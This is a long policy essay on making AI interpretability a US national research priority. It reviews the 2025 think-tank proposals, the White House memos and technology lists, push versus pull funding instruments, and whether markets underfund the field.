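# Interpretability as a National AI Research Priority: The Case for Public Funding and the Choice of Instruments

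## What interpretability research is and what has been proposed

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system behaves as it does. Researchers mostly study the computations inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. AI companies, universities and a handful of start-ups and non-profits do this work. In 2025, several researchers and think tanks asked the United States government to treat the field as a national research priority and to fund it. Their proposals included grants, tax credits and promises to buy tools that nobody had yet built.

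### Why the code does not contain the reasons

A programmer can usually explain the behaviour of conventional software by reading its code. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, the programmer can look for the line that compares the applicant's income with a threshold, and whoever wrote that line can probably explain why they did.

A neural network's code is fairly short. It specifies a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turn an input, such as a passage of text converted to numbers, into a prediction, layer by layer. The numbers to multiply by, called parameters, are not in the code. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, has billions of them. Developers set the parameters through training rather than by hand. They start from random values, show the network a stretch of text, compare its prediction with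 the actual next word, and have a computer adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. By the end, the network can translate Portuguese and debug software, and whatever it uses to do so is in the parameters.

The developers can look at every one of those numbers and still learn very little. No parameter carries a label. A single one typically contributes to many unrelated behaviours, and any given behaviour draws on a great many parameters. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is frank about this: in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) its staff write that a model's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, in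 a remark of April 2025 that appears in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*

### Interpretability, explainability and outside testing

*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with examples that include a health-care chatbot reassuring a patient who has just described a serious symptom. Researchers could work on that failure in quite different ways.

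A tester would send the chatbot several thousand descriptions of symptoms, without examining its internal workings, and count how often it missed something serious. This is outside testing, which includes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). A tester might find that the chatbot fails on 3% of the cases tried, but could not tell from that count alone whether the failures share a cause or how the chatbot will handle a case nobody thought to try.

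An explainability researcher would want the chatbot to give the patient, or the patient's doctor, a reason for its answer. This aim predates current chatbots. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of government documents, traces the first research programme in "explainable AI" to a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research. But a reason can satisfy its reader without being why the chatbot gave that answer. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* asks whether such text reports the steps the model took or is sometimes a plausible fabrication.

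An interpretability researcher would look inside the model for the computation that produced the reassurance. The most ambitious form of this work is mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines it as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that humans can understand.

Researchers usually test a claim about a model's internals by changing those internals and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this test to how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers Austin. It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin from its training text, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

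To find out, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In a stand-in for the model, they saw features for Dallas become active, then features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains that the stand-in replaces parts of the original network with more readable components trained to approximate them. The trace by itself was therefore only a hypothesis about the real model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested this hypothesis by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model then answered Sacramento.

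Swapping the Texas features changed the answer, which is good evidence that they helped produce it rather than merely accompanied it, at least for one question put to one model. Researchers disagree about whether findings like this will ever explain a whole system, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues for doubt.

### The Federation of American Scientists memo

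In the first half of 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, ran a part-time fellowship for people with proposals on AI safety. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduces the six resulting memos, including one fellow's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (Federation of American Scientists, 10 June 2025).

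The fellow's case rests mainly on adoption. The National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body, had warned in 2021 that if AI systems behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. On this view, interpretability would let the army or a hospital use a powerful model with justified confidence.

The fellow also worries about timing. According to the memo, AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to understand model internals reliably, while some experts expected human-level systems as early as 2027. The memo's only source for the companies' estimate is a citation to Amodei. On this timeline, the government would have to deploy systems that nobody understands or hold back and fall behind. The memo also describes three nearer uses: correcting outdated facts inside a model, making it forget memorised secrets, and blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts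 written to get round a model's safety rules. These uses are more hoped for than demonstrated, and the fellow acknowledges that existing techniques for the first two tend to damage the model's performance elsewhere.

The fellow makes three recommendations. The main one is that the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across federal agencies, should name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the White House was revising in 2025. The fellow expects this to shape budget guidance and agency requests to Congress, which would appropriate money for bodies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The agencies would spend it through prizes, grants, "buyer-of-first-resort mechanisms", "advanced market commitments", tax credits and R&D credits.

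An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, once it meets a set specification. A buyer of first resort is a government that buys early versions of a product before private demand exists. The fellow's memo also includes fast grants and challenge-based acquisition, in which an agency publishes a problem and buys from whoever demonstrates a solution.

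Under the second recommendation, federal agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. Government experts would help red-team systems meant for high-stakes use, and interpretability researchers would help fix any weaknesses found. The third recommendation is that agencies buying AI for high-stakes work prefer interpretable systems, for instance by counting ignorance of a system's inner workings as part of its cost.

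Much of this is loosely specified. The list includes "R&D credits" and "tax credits" as separate items, although a research credit is ordinarily a kind of tax credit. The distinction is probably the one the fellow draws a few paragraphs later, between R&D tax credits for AI companies that carry out or invest in interpretability research and tax credits for firms that adopt interpretable AI. If so, the list contains one subsidy for research and another for use, and their effects would be very different. A credit for adopters pays a bank or a hospital to choose one product over another, and it helps researchers only if the extra demand leads to more funding for their work.

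"Interpretable AI" has no definition either, which is a problem because the memo starts from the premise that the most advanced systems are black boxes even to the people who build them. The fellow gets around this by assuming a "gradient of interpretability" along which agencies could rank their options. But the memo switches between ranking companies by the effort they put into interpretability and ranking systems by how well anybody understands them. A company could employ a large interpretability team and still sell an opaque model. The fellow concedes that a ranking is currently hard to define and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could start on metrics.

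The memo also contains no dollar amounts, so a budget official could not tell from it whether the request was for $5 million or $5 billion.

### Other calls in 2025

The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, had been making a similar case since at least October 2023, when its co-founder testified to a committee of the House of Representatives. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, argued that companies naturally spend less on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial applications, and that public money should therefore steer the direction of research. He called for a programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to chart what goes on inside the most advanced models. He listed benchmarking and evaluation as a separate priority, matching the distinction above between interpretability and outside testing.

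The Institute for Progress (2025) repeated the genome comparison on 15 March 2025, in its reply to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It also kept the market argument but changed the supporting reasons. In 2023 Watney had talked about trustworthy systems in health care, finance and criminal justice as well as national security. In 2025 the Institute put more weight on exports and defence, arguing that American models would sell better abroad if they were more reliable and that reliability problems were slowing military deployment.

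This proposal comes closest of all the 2025 proposals to describing a purchase. Defence and intelligence agencies would write target product profiles, documents that set out what kind of interpretability they want from a model. The government would then offer tiered prizes for separate parts of the problem, such as circuit discovery (finding which parts of a network carry out a given task). It would also commit to buying solutions that met its criteria, which had not yet been written.

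Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, answered the same White House request with a different diagnosis. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, which gave drug companies a mastery that blind trial and error could not, and they expect firms that understand AI to overtake firms that only train it. They think limited access to models holds American researchers back. Most leading American developers kept their models' internals closed, so research on "reasoning" models, which work through a long internal monologue before answering, had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose parameters anyone could download.

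Bau and his co-authors therefore wanted sustained funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets outsiders run experiments on a model's internals without copying its parameters. They also asked for a NIST working group on standards and for dedicated computing resources. Bau directs the Fabric, and two of his three co-authors helped found organisations that do interpretability work. They know the field far better than most people who write policy memos, but they might also receive some of the funding they recommend.

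The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, replied on 23 June 2025 to a separate request about the R&D Strategic Plan itself. In *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), it put American firms' AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion and argued that certain kinds of research would still be underfunded if commercial incentives alone guided spending. It listed interpretability with robustness and explainability under reliability for national security, but the published summary does not define any of these terms. An agency could therefore satisfy that wording by funding only work on user-facing explanations, without learning anything about what happens inside a model.

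These diagnoses have different remedies. Public funding may well fix the problem if companies neglect interpretability because it is unprofitable. But if researchers lack access to the models, a university grant will not provide it, and the government would have to negotiate for access or require it.

### Push and pull funding

Economists divide research funding into push and pull. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for effort before anyone knows the result. With pull funding, such as a prize or an advance market commitment, the government promises money in advance and pays it only for a result.

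Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has $10 million and wants a tool that detects a certain kind of hidden flaw in a model. It can give ten teams $1 million each, or promise $10 million to the first team whose tool works. If every team fails, the agency loses the grant money but would still have the prize money. The Institute for Progress recommends prizes because they let an agency set an ambitious goal without risking a significant loss. But prizes shift the risk to the teams. A team that would have to spend $3 million on the attempt, and gives itself a one-in-five chance of winning, can expect to win $2 million on average. Unless it has other reasons to try, it will not compete until the prize exceeds $15 million.

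Among the memo's instruments, grants are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding. A research tax credit is closer to push because a firm receives it for qualifying spending whether or not it discovers anything, although the firm chooses the project and normally bears most of the cost. Early government purchasing is closer to pull because the government pays only for a product. But an agency that buys existing products without committing in advance gives researchers less reason to start.

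Pull funding also needs a test precise enough to determine when to release the money, which push funding does not. For interpretability, somebody would have to define what counts as explaining a model, and the Federation of American Scientists memo itself describes standardised metrics for the field as "potentially premature".

The proposals leave a government to decide whether to designate interpretability a strategic priority and how to pay for the research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended the designation, as Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported.

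## What it means to name a research field a strategic priority

When a government names a research field a strategic priority, it asks its agencies to favour that field when they request and spend money. The designation provides no money, and in the United States many people have to act before a researcher receives a grant. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the White House named interpretability in three official documents. It left the field out of a fourth, the memo that guides agencies' next budget requests, where a mention might have mattered more.

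### Designations, appropriations and programmes

An appropriation is a law in which Congress allows an agency to spend up to a certain sum for a certain purpose. The purpose is usually broad; the National Science Foundation's main research account, for example, pays for astronomy and sociology as well as computer science. A ring-fenced budget is narrower, because the agency may spend it on only one subject. Agencies run funded programmes, each with a manager, a published call for proposals and money to award.

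An agency can run a research programme in a field that has not been named a priority. DARPA issued its call for explainable AI proposals in August 2016, two months before the first national AI research plan appeared. Naming a field a priority also does not guarantee a programme, because agencies can leave their existing work unchanged.

The effect of a priority designation is hard to judge from outside because an agency can report the same increase whether it funds more research or relabels existing grants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency spends $100 million a year on AI research, including $4 million on interpretability. The White House names the field a priority, and a year later the agency reports spending $10 million on it. The agency may have moved $6 million from other AI research. Or it may have reclassified $6 million in existing "trustworthy AI" grants that touched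 on explanation, in which case no researcher has done anything differently. Ring-fencing $10 million would not rule out relabeling, since the agency could count old projects toward that sum, but it would give Congress a specific amount to ask about.

### From a plan to a grant

In the United States, the process starts with a strategic plan. *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2019) describes that year's AI plan as guidance for the agencies that fund research, which is roughly accurate. Such a plan sets aims for several years but leaves others to decide the funding amounts.

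Each year the heads of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then send the agencies a memo listing research priorities for a fiscal year that begins roughly a year later. Each agency draws up its budget request using the memo as guidance. OMB cuts or alters these requests and assembles them into the President's budget request, which the President sends to Congress. Congress decides how much each agency gets, in appropriations that rarely mention anything as specific as interpretability. The agency then publishes a call for proposals, reviewers rank what comes in, and the agency makes its awards.

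A priority designation takes a long time to affect research funding. Agencies received their guidance for fiscal 2027 in September 2025, but that fiscal year begins on 1 October 2026, so the money the guidance was meant to influence could not reach a laboratory before then. Much of it will probably arrive well into 2027, because agencies still have to write calls for proposals and review the submissions. The Federation of American Scientists memo warned that human-level systems might arrive in 2027. If they do, a designation that works through the ordinary budget is unlikely to help much.

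The sequence can fail at any step. The White House may never finish the plan, or may drop a field from the next memo. An agency may decide that a priority has little to do with its mission. In most years Congress doesn't pass its appropriations on time, and agencies then run on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending and generally forbids new programmes. An agency that has money and issues a call for proposals may still receive few good ones if the people able to write them work at AI companies.

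A field can also become a higher priority at an agency whose budget is shrinking. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. In July it named the Foundation as a partner in a proposed interpretability programme. Congress refused most of the cut, but if it had agreed, interpretability could have become a higher priority at the Foundation and still received less money.

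### What Washington has put in writing

Explainability, an older and broader aim than interpretability, has been in the national AI research plan since the first edition in 2016. That edition listed explainability and transparency among the things researchers had to improve before people could rely on AI systems. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), a page from the programme that coordinates federal computing research, the 2023 update reused text from the 2016 and 2019 editions, described the 2019 strategies as broadly valid and added one on international collaboration.

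When a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists asked in June 2025 for interpretability to become a strategic priority, the plan had already included a closely related goal for almost nine years. Several groups still complained in 2025 that the government was neglecting the field. The older wording may have been the problem, because user-facing explanations would satisfy it, as they would the CNAS proposal. The plan may also have had little influence on spending, whichever name it used. *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the plan has always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. If so, a field that needs ten years of steady funding should not rely on the plan to provide it.

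The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, was more specific. One section covers interpretability together with AI control (keeping a system within limits even when it misbehaves) and robustness (making a system hold up under unusual or hostile inputs). It argues, much as the fellow did, that models nobody can explain are hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

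The document makes three recommendations. DARPA should lead a technology development programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Several agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses. The "forthcoming" National AI R&D Strategic Plan should prioritise fundamental advances in all three fields. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the document's provisions on interpretability and control. Its fellow's memo had come out six weeks earlier, but the Institute for Progress and Bau and his colleagues had asked for similar things in March, so the memo should not get too much of the credit.

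The first recommendation is more useful than the third because it specifies what DARPA should launch, and anyone can check whether DARPA has launched it. The third depends on a document that does not seem to have appeared.

The White House asked for comments on the new plan on 29 April 2025 and closed the request a month later, with 332 responses according to NITRD. At the end of June 2026, NITRD's list of publications still showed the 2023 update as the latest edition. The two White House documents on research priorities that followed, in July and August 2026, do not mention a new one. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of progress up to 27 August, does not mention one either.

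The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) refers to an AI plan that OSTP still owes, but that plan is separate from this one. The White House promised it in August 2026 as a follow-up to its national security strategy for technology. The plan discussed here may also come out under a different name because, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents.

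### Two budget memos, ten months apart

Interpretability has appeared in the annual budget memo once. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (September 2025) reported that Russell Vought, the director of OMB, and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had sent agency heads their priorities for fiscal 2027. The White House memo lists five budget priorities, and the first covers six technologies, beginning with AI. For basic AI research, it names four areas of emphasis, including "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems". Steerability presumably means how readily an operator can direct a system's behaviour.

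This passage in the memo is the closest that interpretability has come to a designation with budgetary force. Its wording is more specific than the references to explainability in the older plans, and only three other areas receive the same emphasis. The memo also lists the evaluation and measurement of AI as a separate priority, so an agency could not easily claim that a new benchmark satisfied both. But the passage specifies no amount of funding. It also groups interpretability with two other properties that researchers can improve without understanding how a model works. For example, developers make models more steerable mainly by training them on examples of the behaviour they want, and an agency that funded more of this work could truthfully say it had followed the memo.

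The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), came out on 21 July 2026. It sets out priorities for fiscal 2028 over fourteen pages and does not mention interpretability, AI control or AI robustness. Nearly all of its discussion of AI concerns the use of AI in other sciences, above all in the Genesis Mission, a government effort to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

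They justified this emphasis by writing that the Genesis Mission should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They did not name those subfields, and the next section covers whether interpretability is one of them.

A programme officer who wanted to fund interpretability could no longer cite a line in the current memo that names it. An interpretability researcher could still write a proposal to fit the memo's broader priorities. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to spend a larger share on foundational research, and their list for mathematics and computer science includes the foundations of data science and the mathematics of optimisation and control. They also tell agencies funding AI for science to prefer work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. But researchers in hundreds of other fields can make the same kind of case for funding.

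The White House had asked agencies to emphasise interpretability in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By then, agencies had already had the following year's memo for ten weeks. An agency considering a five-year interpretability programme would have had one memo in favour of it and a later one that did not mention interpretability.

The 2026 memo supports the instruments that the Federation of American Scientists fellow wanted to use much more strongly than its predecessor did. In it, Kratsios and Vought encourage fast grants, ambitious prizes and experiments with advance market commitments. Every agency with at least $3 billion in research budget authority for fiscal 2026 has 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit a plan for adopting the new practices, with timelines and the offices responsible. The memo requires no comparable plan for the research topics, which agencies are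 to consider "as appropriate" and account for in the ordinary budget process. Interpretability would have to compete with everything else for funding through the new methods.

### The August 2026 technology list

Interpretability reappeared four weeks later in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), whose updated list of critical and emerging technologies includes "Interpretability and control" among the twelve subfields of AI and autonomy. In the strategy, the White House asks the relevant agencies to include in their research "a dedicated focus on maintaining U.S. leadership" in the listed areas.

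That request applies to the fourteen areas, not to each subfield. A defence agency could meet it in full by spending its AI money on drone swarms, since "multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence" is also on the list. The White House says that the subfields illustrate each area and are not meant to be comprehensive. This is sensible because nobody can fully foresee which technologies will emerge, but it means that being listed makes little difference to a subfield. The strategy does not define interpretability or describe what leadership in it would look like. It tells agencies to prioritise the listed areas when they form partnerships with companies for early- and mid-stage development, and to carry more of the cost of critical security needs where companies have less incentive to invest. It also says that the administration may shift research money towards national priorities within a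 budget year. But it specifies no amount for interpretability, and it acknowledges that Congress has to authorise and appropriate the funding.

The more useful part may be the promise of separate plans for each listed technology "at the next level of detail". A plan for AI could set a research target for interpretability and name an agency to pursue it. It could also address access to models, which Bau and his colleagues saw as the main obstacle. The government has told agencies that interpretability is critical, but the August strategy never mentions open-weight models, as The Next Web noticed. Most outside researchers have to use these models, whose parameters anyone can download. The White House itself observed in 2025 that academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

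For now, American guidance differs by audience. Officials planning defence or intelligence research can cite a current document that names interpretability. The budget memo gives officials planning civilian research for fiscal 2028 no such support, though it does not forbid them to fund the field.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, naming a priority leads more directly to funding. The member states and the European Parliament agree a research budget for seven years at a time, and the European Commission then publishes work programmes that list specific topics, each with an indicative budget. When the Commission included a topic called "Explainable and Robust AI" in its calls for 2024, researchers could apply within months, without another parliamentary vote. The drawback is that the topic is again worded as "explainable", which leaves the same loophole.

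Britain has moved more directly to funding research. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public and private backers. Interpretability is one of several fields it supports. The sum is small by the standards of American research agencies, but it gave researchers grants to apply for, which a priority listing alone does not.

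### Whether money follows a designation

The designations of interpretability as a priority are too recent to show up in spending, so the best evidence comes from older American initiatives. Two of them grew enormously after a president announced them, though in different ways.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Reported federal spending on nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, rose from about $270 million in fiscal 2000 to $464 million in 2001 and about $1.9 billion in 2010. This growth appears to be the result that advocates of naming a field a strategic priority hope for.

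The nanotechnology initiative has never had a central fund. Its total is the sum of what each participating agency reports spending on nanotechnology from its own, broader appropriations. Chemists and materials scientists had worked at the nanoscale for years without calling it nanotechnology, and once the word attracted funding, they and their agencies had a strong incentive to use it. Some of the reported growth must therefore be old work under a new name, but the totals do not show how much.

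A 2008 audit suggests how loosely agencies could apply the labels. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 119 projects that agencies had reported for fiscal 2006 as research into the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. It found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were not primarily about those risks. The auditors checked how agencies had classified projects within the nanotechnology initiative, not whether the projects predated it. Still, the case resembles interpretability fairly closely, because risk research was a small, respected part of a popular field, and several agencies wanted to show that they supported it but lacked clear guidance on what to count.

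Relabelling cannot explain everything, however. The Department of Energy built five new nanotechnology research centres in the same decade, which it could not have done just by reclassifying existing grants. In 2003 Congress also passed a law authorising the initiative and giving it a permanent structure. It seems fair to conclude that the designation helped bring in new money, but that the headline figures overstate the amount.

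After this growth, reported spending on nanotechnology fell to about $1.55 billion in fiscal 2013, a year of general budget cuts, even though the field was still officially a national initiative. Spending later recovered.

The BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013 to develop tools for recording and understanding brain activity, is easier to track because much of its money had its own budget line. At the National Institutes of Health, the largest agency involved, spending on the initiative rose from $46 million in fiscal 2014 to $680 million in fiscal 2023, far faster than the agency's overall budget.

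A large part of this came from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress set aside about $1.5 billion for the initiative over ten years. The law set the amount for each year, which was $450 million in fiscal 2023 but only $172 million in fiscal 2024. Congress did not make up the difference from ordinary appropriations, so the initiative's budget at the Institutes fell by about 40% that year, to $402 million. In fiscal 2025 it fell again, to $321 million.

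The BRAIN Initiative remained a national priority after the cut, and only the amount set in statute changed. This is an argument for ring-fencing, which had made most of the growth possible, but also a reason for caution. Other parts of an agency may come to regard a field with its own money as already provided for, and may be reluctant to give up their own funds when that money ends.

Both initiatives had a president's personal backing, an identifiable budget request in the first year, and eventually an act of Congress, all of which interpretability lacks. Neither is evidence that a phrase in a strategic plan would have had the same effect. The comparison is also biased, because people remember the initiatives that grew, while fields that the White House listed once and Congress then ignored leave little record.

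### Whether anyone could tell

Suppose that the recent designations do work and agencies double their spending on interpretability. The published budget data would probably not reveal it.

The main source is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on federal computing research. It puts the White House's request for fiscal 2026 at $7.8 billion, including $2.8 billion for AI. Agencies report their spending under twelve headings, which include AI but not interpretability. The AI heading covers basic methods, collaboration between people and machines, security, datasets, and standards and evaluation. An interpretability grant could count as basic methods or security, or arguably as standards and evaluation, but in any case it would be reported only as part of the AI total.

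NITRD also says in the report that the $2.8 billion request "supports the priorities outlined in America's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025". But the President had sent that budget to Congress on 2 May 2025, almost three months before the Action Plan came out, so the plan cannot have been the reason for the request. The wording is probably innocent, since officials writing in 2026 would naturally describe a budget in the language of current policy, but the same habit makes the nanotechnology totals hard to interpret.

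Spending figures are also published late. The supplement for fiscal 2026 came out in May 2026, more than halfway through that fiscal year, and its latest figures for actual spending are for fiscal 2024. If that pattern holds, actual spending for fiscal 2027, the first year for which the White House asked agencies to emphasise interpretability, will not appear until about 2029.

NITRD could fix this at little cost by tracking interpretability as a subcategory of AI, as it already does for advanced wireless research within communications. Someone would have to write a definition strict enough to exclude user-facing explanations and ordinary testing. Agencies would have to apply it to past years as well as new ones, because without a baseline the first report would show only how thoroughly each agency had searched its files. None of the 2025 proposals discussed so far makes such tracking a condition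 of the designation.

### The objection that long lists bind nobody

A sceptic might say that this takes the documents too seriously. The August 2026 list has 87 subfields across fourteen areas, including high-entropy alloys, brain-computer interfaces and crewed spaceflight. With a list that long, an agency can fund almost anything it likes and cite a listed subfield to justify it. Advocates lobby for their fields to be included, officials add them because they give up nothing by doing so, and each addition makes the other listings slightly less valuable.

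The Action Plan's record gives this some support. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations and found that the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. The center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Progress was best where an agency could comply by issuing a document, and weaker where a recommendation needed appropriations or sustained coordination between agencies. A new strategic plan is only a document, so on this evidence it should have been among the easier items, but the White House does not appear to have published one after more than fourteen months.

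A list that cannot compel an agency may still give someone inside it grounds to act. A programme officer who wants to fund interpretability has to persuade a superior, which is easier with a White House memo to cite. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) suggested that two newly released White House documents could disrupt which scientists and projects get federal money. The length of the list also matters, since being one of four emphases in basic AI research, as in the fiscal 2027 memo, is worth considerably more than being one of 87 subfields.

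Designation is also nearly free for the government, so even a small effect would justify it. The burden falls mainly on the advocates, who can make only a limited number of requests of a busy administration. If they use one to ask for a sentence in the strategic plan, they may get it and find that the next budget memo leaves it out, as happened in July 2026. They would probably do better to ask for a named agency, a sum and a reporting category, even if the White House agreed to only one of them.

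## Whether markets underfund interpretability

A named agency with a named sum would still waste public money if AI companies were going to pay for the same research anyway. The usual case for public spending is that they will not, because a company acting in its own interest buys less interpretability research than would be good for everyone. Watney described this to Congress in 2023 as a market failure, and several later proposals take it for granted. Written out, the argument has four premises:

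1. Interpretability findings are knowledge that other people can use without paying.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of the failures that better understanding would prevent.
3. Private spending on interpretability therefore falls short of what would be worthwhile for society.
4. Public money would add to private spending rather than replace it.

Advocates of public funding tend to emphasize that anyone can use interpretability findings for free and that AI failures can do great harm. These points don't establish that the field needs a subsidy or that a subsidy would produce much more research. A field can greatly benefit outsiders without needing a subsidy, and even if it does need one, it may have so few researchers that new money mainly raises their pay.

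### When a spillover justifies a subsidy

Suppose an interpretability project costs 20 units. It is worth 10 to the developer that could carry it out and 40 to society as a whole, including the developer. The developer would lose 10 on the project, so it doesn't do it, and society forgoes a net gain of 20. The government could fix this with a grant. Any grant above 10 would make the project profitable for the developer, so the government need not cover the full cost.

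Suppose that the developer's own benefit is 25 and nothing else changes. The developer does the project without public funding and comes out 5 ahead. If the government pays the 20 anyway, it gets no additional research, and the developer's shareholders are 20 better off. Other people still receive benefits worth 15 without paying for them. An advocate could truthfully call that a spillover, but it no longer affects whether the project happens.

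Officials cannot observe whether the developer's benefit is 10 or 25. The developer has a better idea, but also an incentive to say 10. Watney suggested that the government share the cost of such public goods with companies and philanthropies, which would limit the waste. If the government paid slightly more than half, the reluctant developer would go ahead, and the government would waste about 10 rather than 20 on a developer that would have gone ahead without help.

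Whether markets underfund interpretability depends on the next project that companies have so far left undone. Companies tend to choose the projects that are most profitable for them, so the question isn't settled by the fact that they have well-staffed interpretability teams or that everybody benefits from those teams' work.

### Which findings other people can use

Interpretability findings are cheap to copy. Once Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, anyone could try the method on another network without paying Anthropic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also released tools that outsiders can run on open-weight models. Economists call such knowledge non-rival, because one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others.

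Some findings are more useful to outsiders than others, however. A method for finding features may work on many networks. But a rival could do little with a description of the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku from Dallas to Austin, because it concerns a single model whose internals nobody outside Anthropic can inspect. The claim about free use is therefore strongest for general methods and studies of models anyone can download, and weakest for detailed explanations of proprietary models, even though hospitals and armies would probably most want these.

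A company can also keep a method secret. If it can use that method to build a better product, it has about as much reason to invest in it as in any other engineering. Society loses later, when everyone else has to repeat the work or do without it. Advocates sometimes argue both that companies underinvest because their rivals would benefit and that companies hide their results, so nobody else benefits. Both arguments may be true of the field, but they can hardly both apply to the same finding.

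This changes what the government should pay for. Suppose the developer whose project costs 20 and brings it 25 would get only 22 if it published the findings, because publishing would help its rivals. It would do the project anyway but not publish, so a research grant would achieve nothing. A payment of slightly more than 3 would persuade it to publish, and the rest of society would gain 18. CNAS's 2025 submission came close to this point when it asked for federal support where companies lack commercial incentives to prioritise or publish research.

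Advocates of public funding tend to respond to the existence of private teams by arguing that companies study their own models and may not tell anyone what they find. That is fair, but it supports public funding only if the money comes with a duty to publish. Even then, outsiders could not check a published claim about a closed model. A university group with a grant would publish more freely but would mostly have to study open-weight models, and someone would still have to show that its findings held for the models companies sell.

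### Who pays when a model fails

If a health-care chatbot reassures a patient who is having a heart attack, the patient suffers most of the harm. The developer may lose a contract, some sales and perhaps a lawsuit. How much of the harm it pays for depends on courts and contracts, but it will rarely pay for all of it. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so a large enough accident would bankrupt the developer and leave others to bear the remaining losses.

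So developers probably have too little reason to prevent failures. But this is at least as good an argument for liability as for research grants. A developer that had to pay for the harm its models caused would look for the cheapest way to prevent it, which might be interpretability, more outside testing or a decision not to release the model. A government that subsidises interpretability has already chosen the method. Supporters of the subsidy can answer that liability law is slow, and that courts struggle to assign blame when nobody can explain why a model did what it did. If so, better interpretability would also make liability more effective.

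The premise that markets underfund interpretability is also in tension with the case for adoption made by the Federation of American Scientists fellow and the Institute for Progress. If hospitals, armies and foreign customers strongly want better-understood models, they should be willing to pay for them, and developers should be happy to supply them. A persuasive argument about adoption therefore makes the market failure less obvious.

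Both arguments can hold if buyers cannot check what they are getting. A hospital has no good way to distinguish a vendor that understands its model from one that only claims to, so it won't pay extra for the understanding, and the vendor has little reason to acquire it. Because the market fails for lack of a trustworthy measure, an agreed test of how well a vendor understands its model might help more than a research grant, but no one knows how to write such a test.

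### What private funders already do

AI companies do not publish their interpretability budgets, so outsiders cannot tell how much the private sector spends. It clearly spends something, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all employed interpretability researchers and published their work.

Investors have also backed companies that do little besides interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, and reportedly raised another $150 million in February 2026. Some of this money will go to sales staff and computing bills rather than research. Still, the investors presumably expect customers to pay for at least some of what interpretability researchers learn, which counts against the idea that nobody can make money from it.

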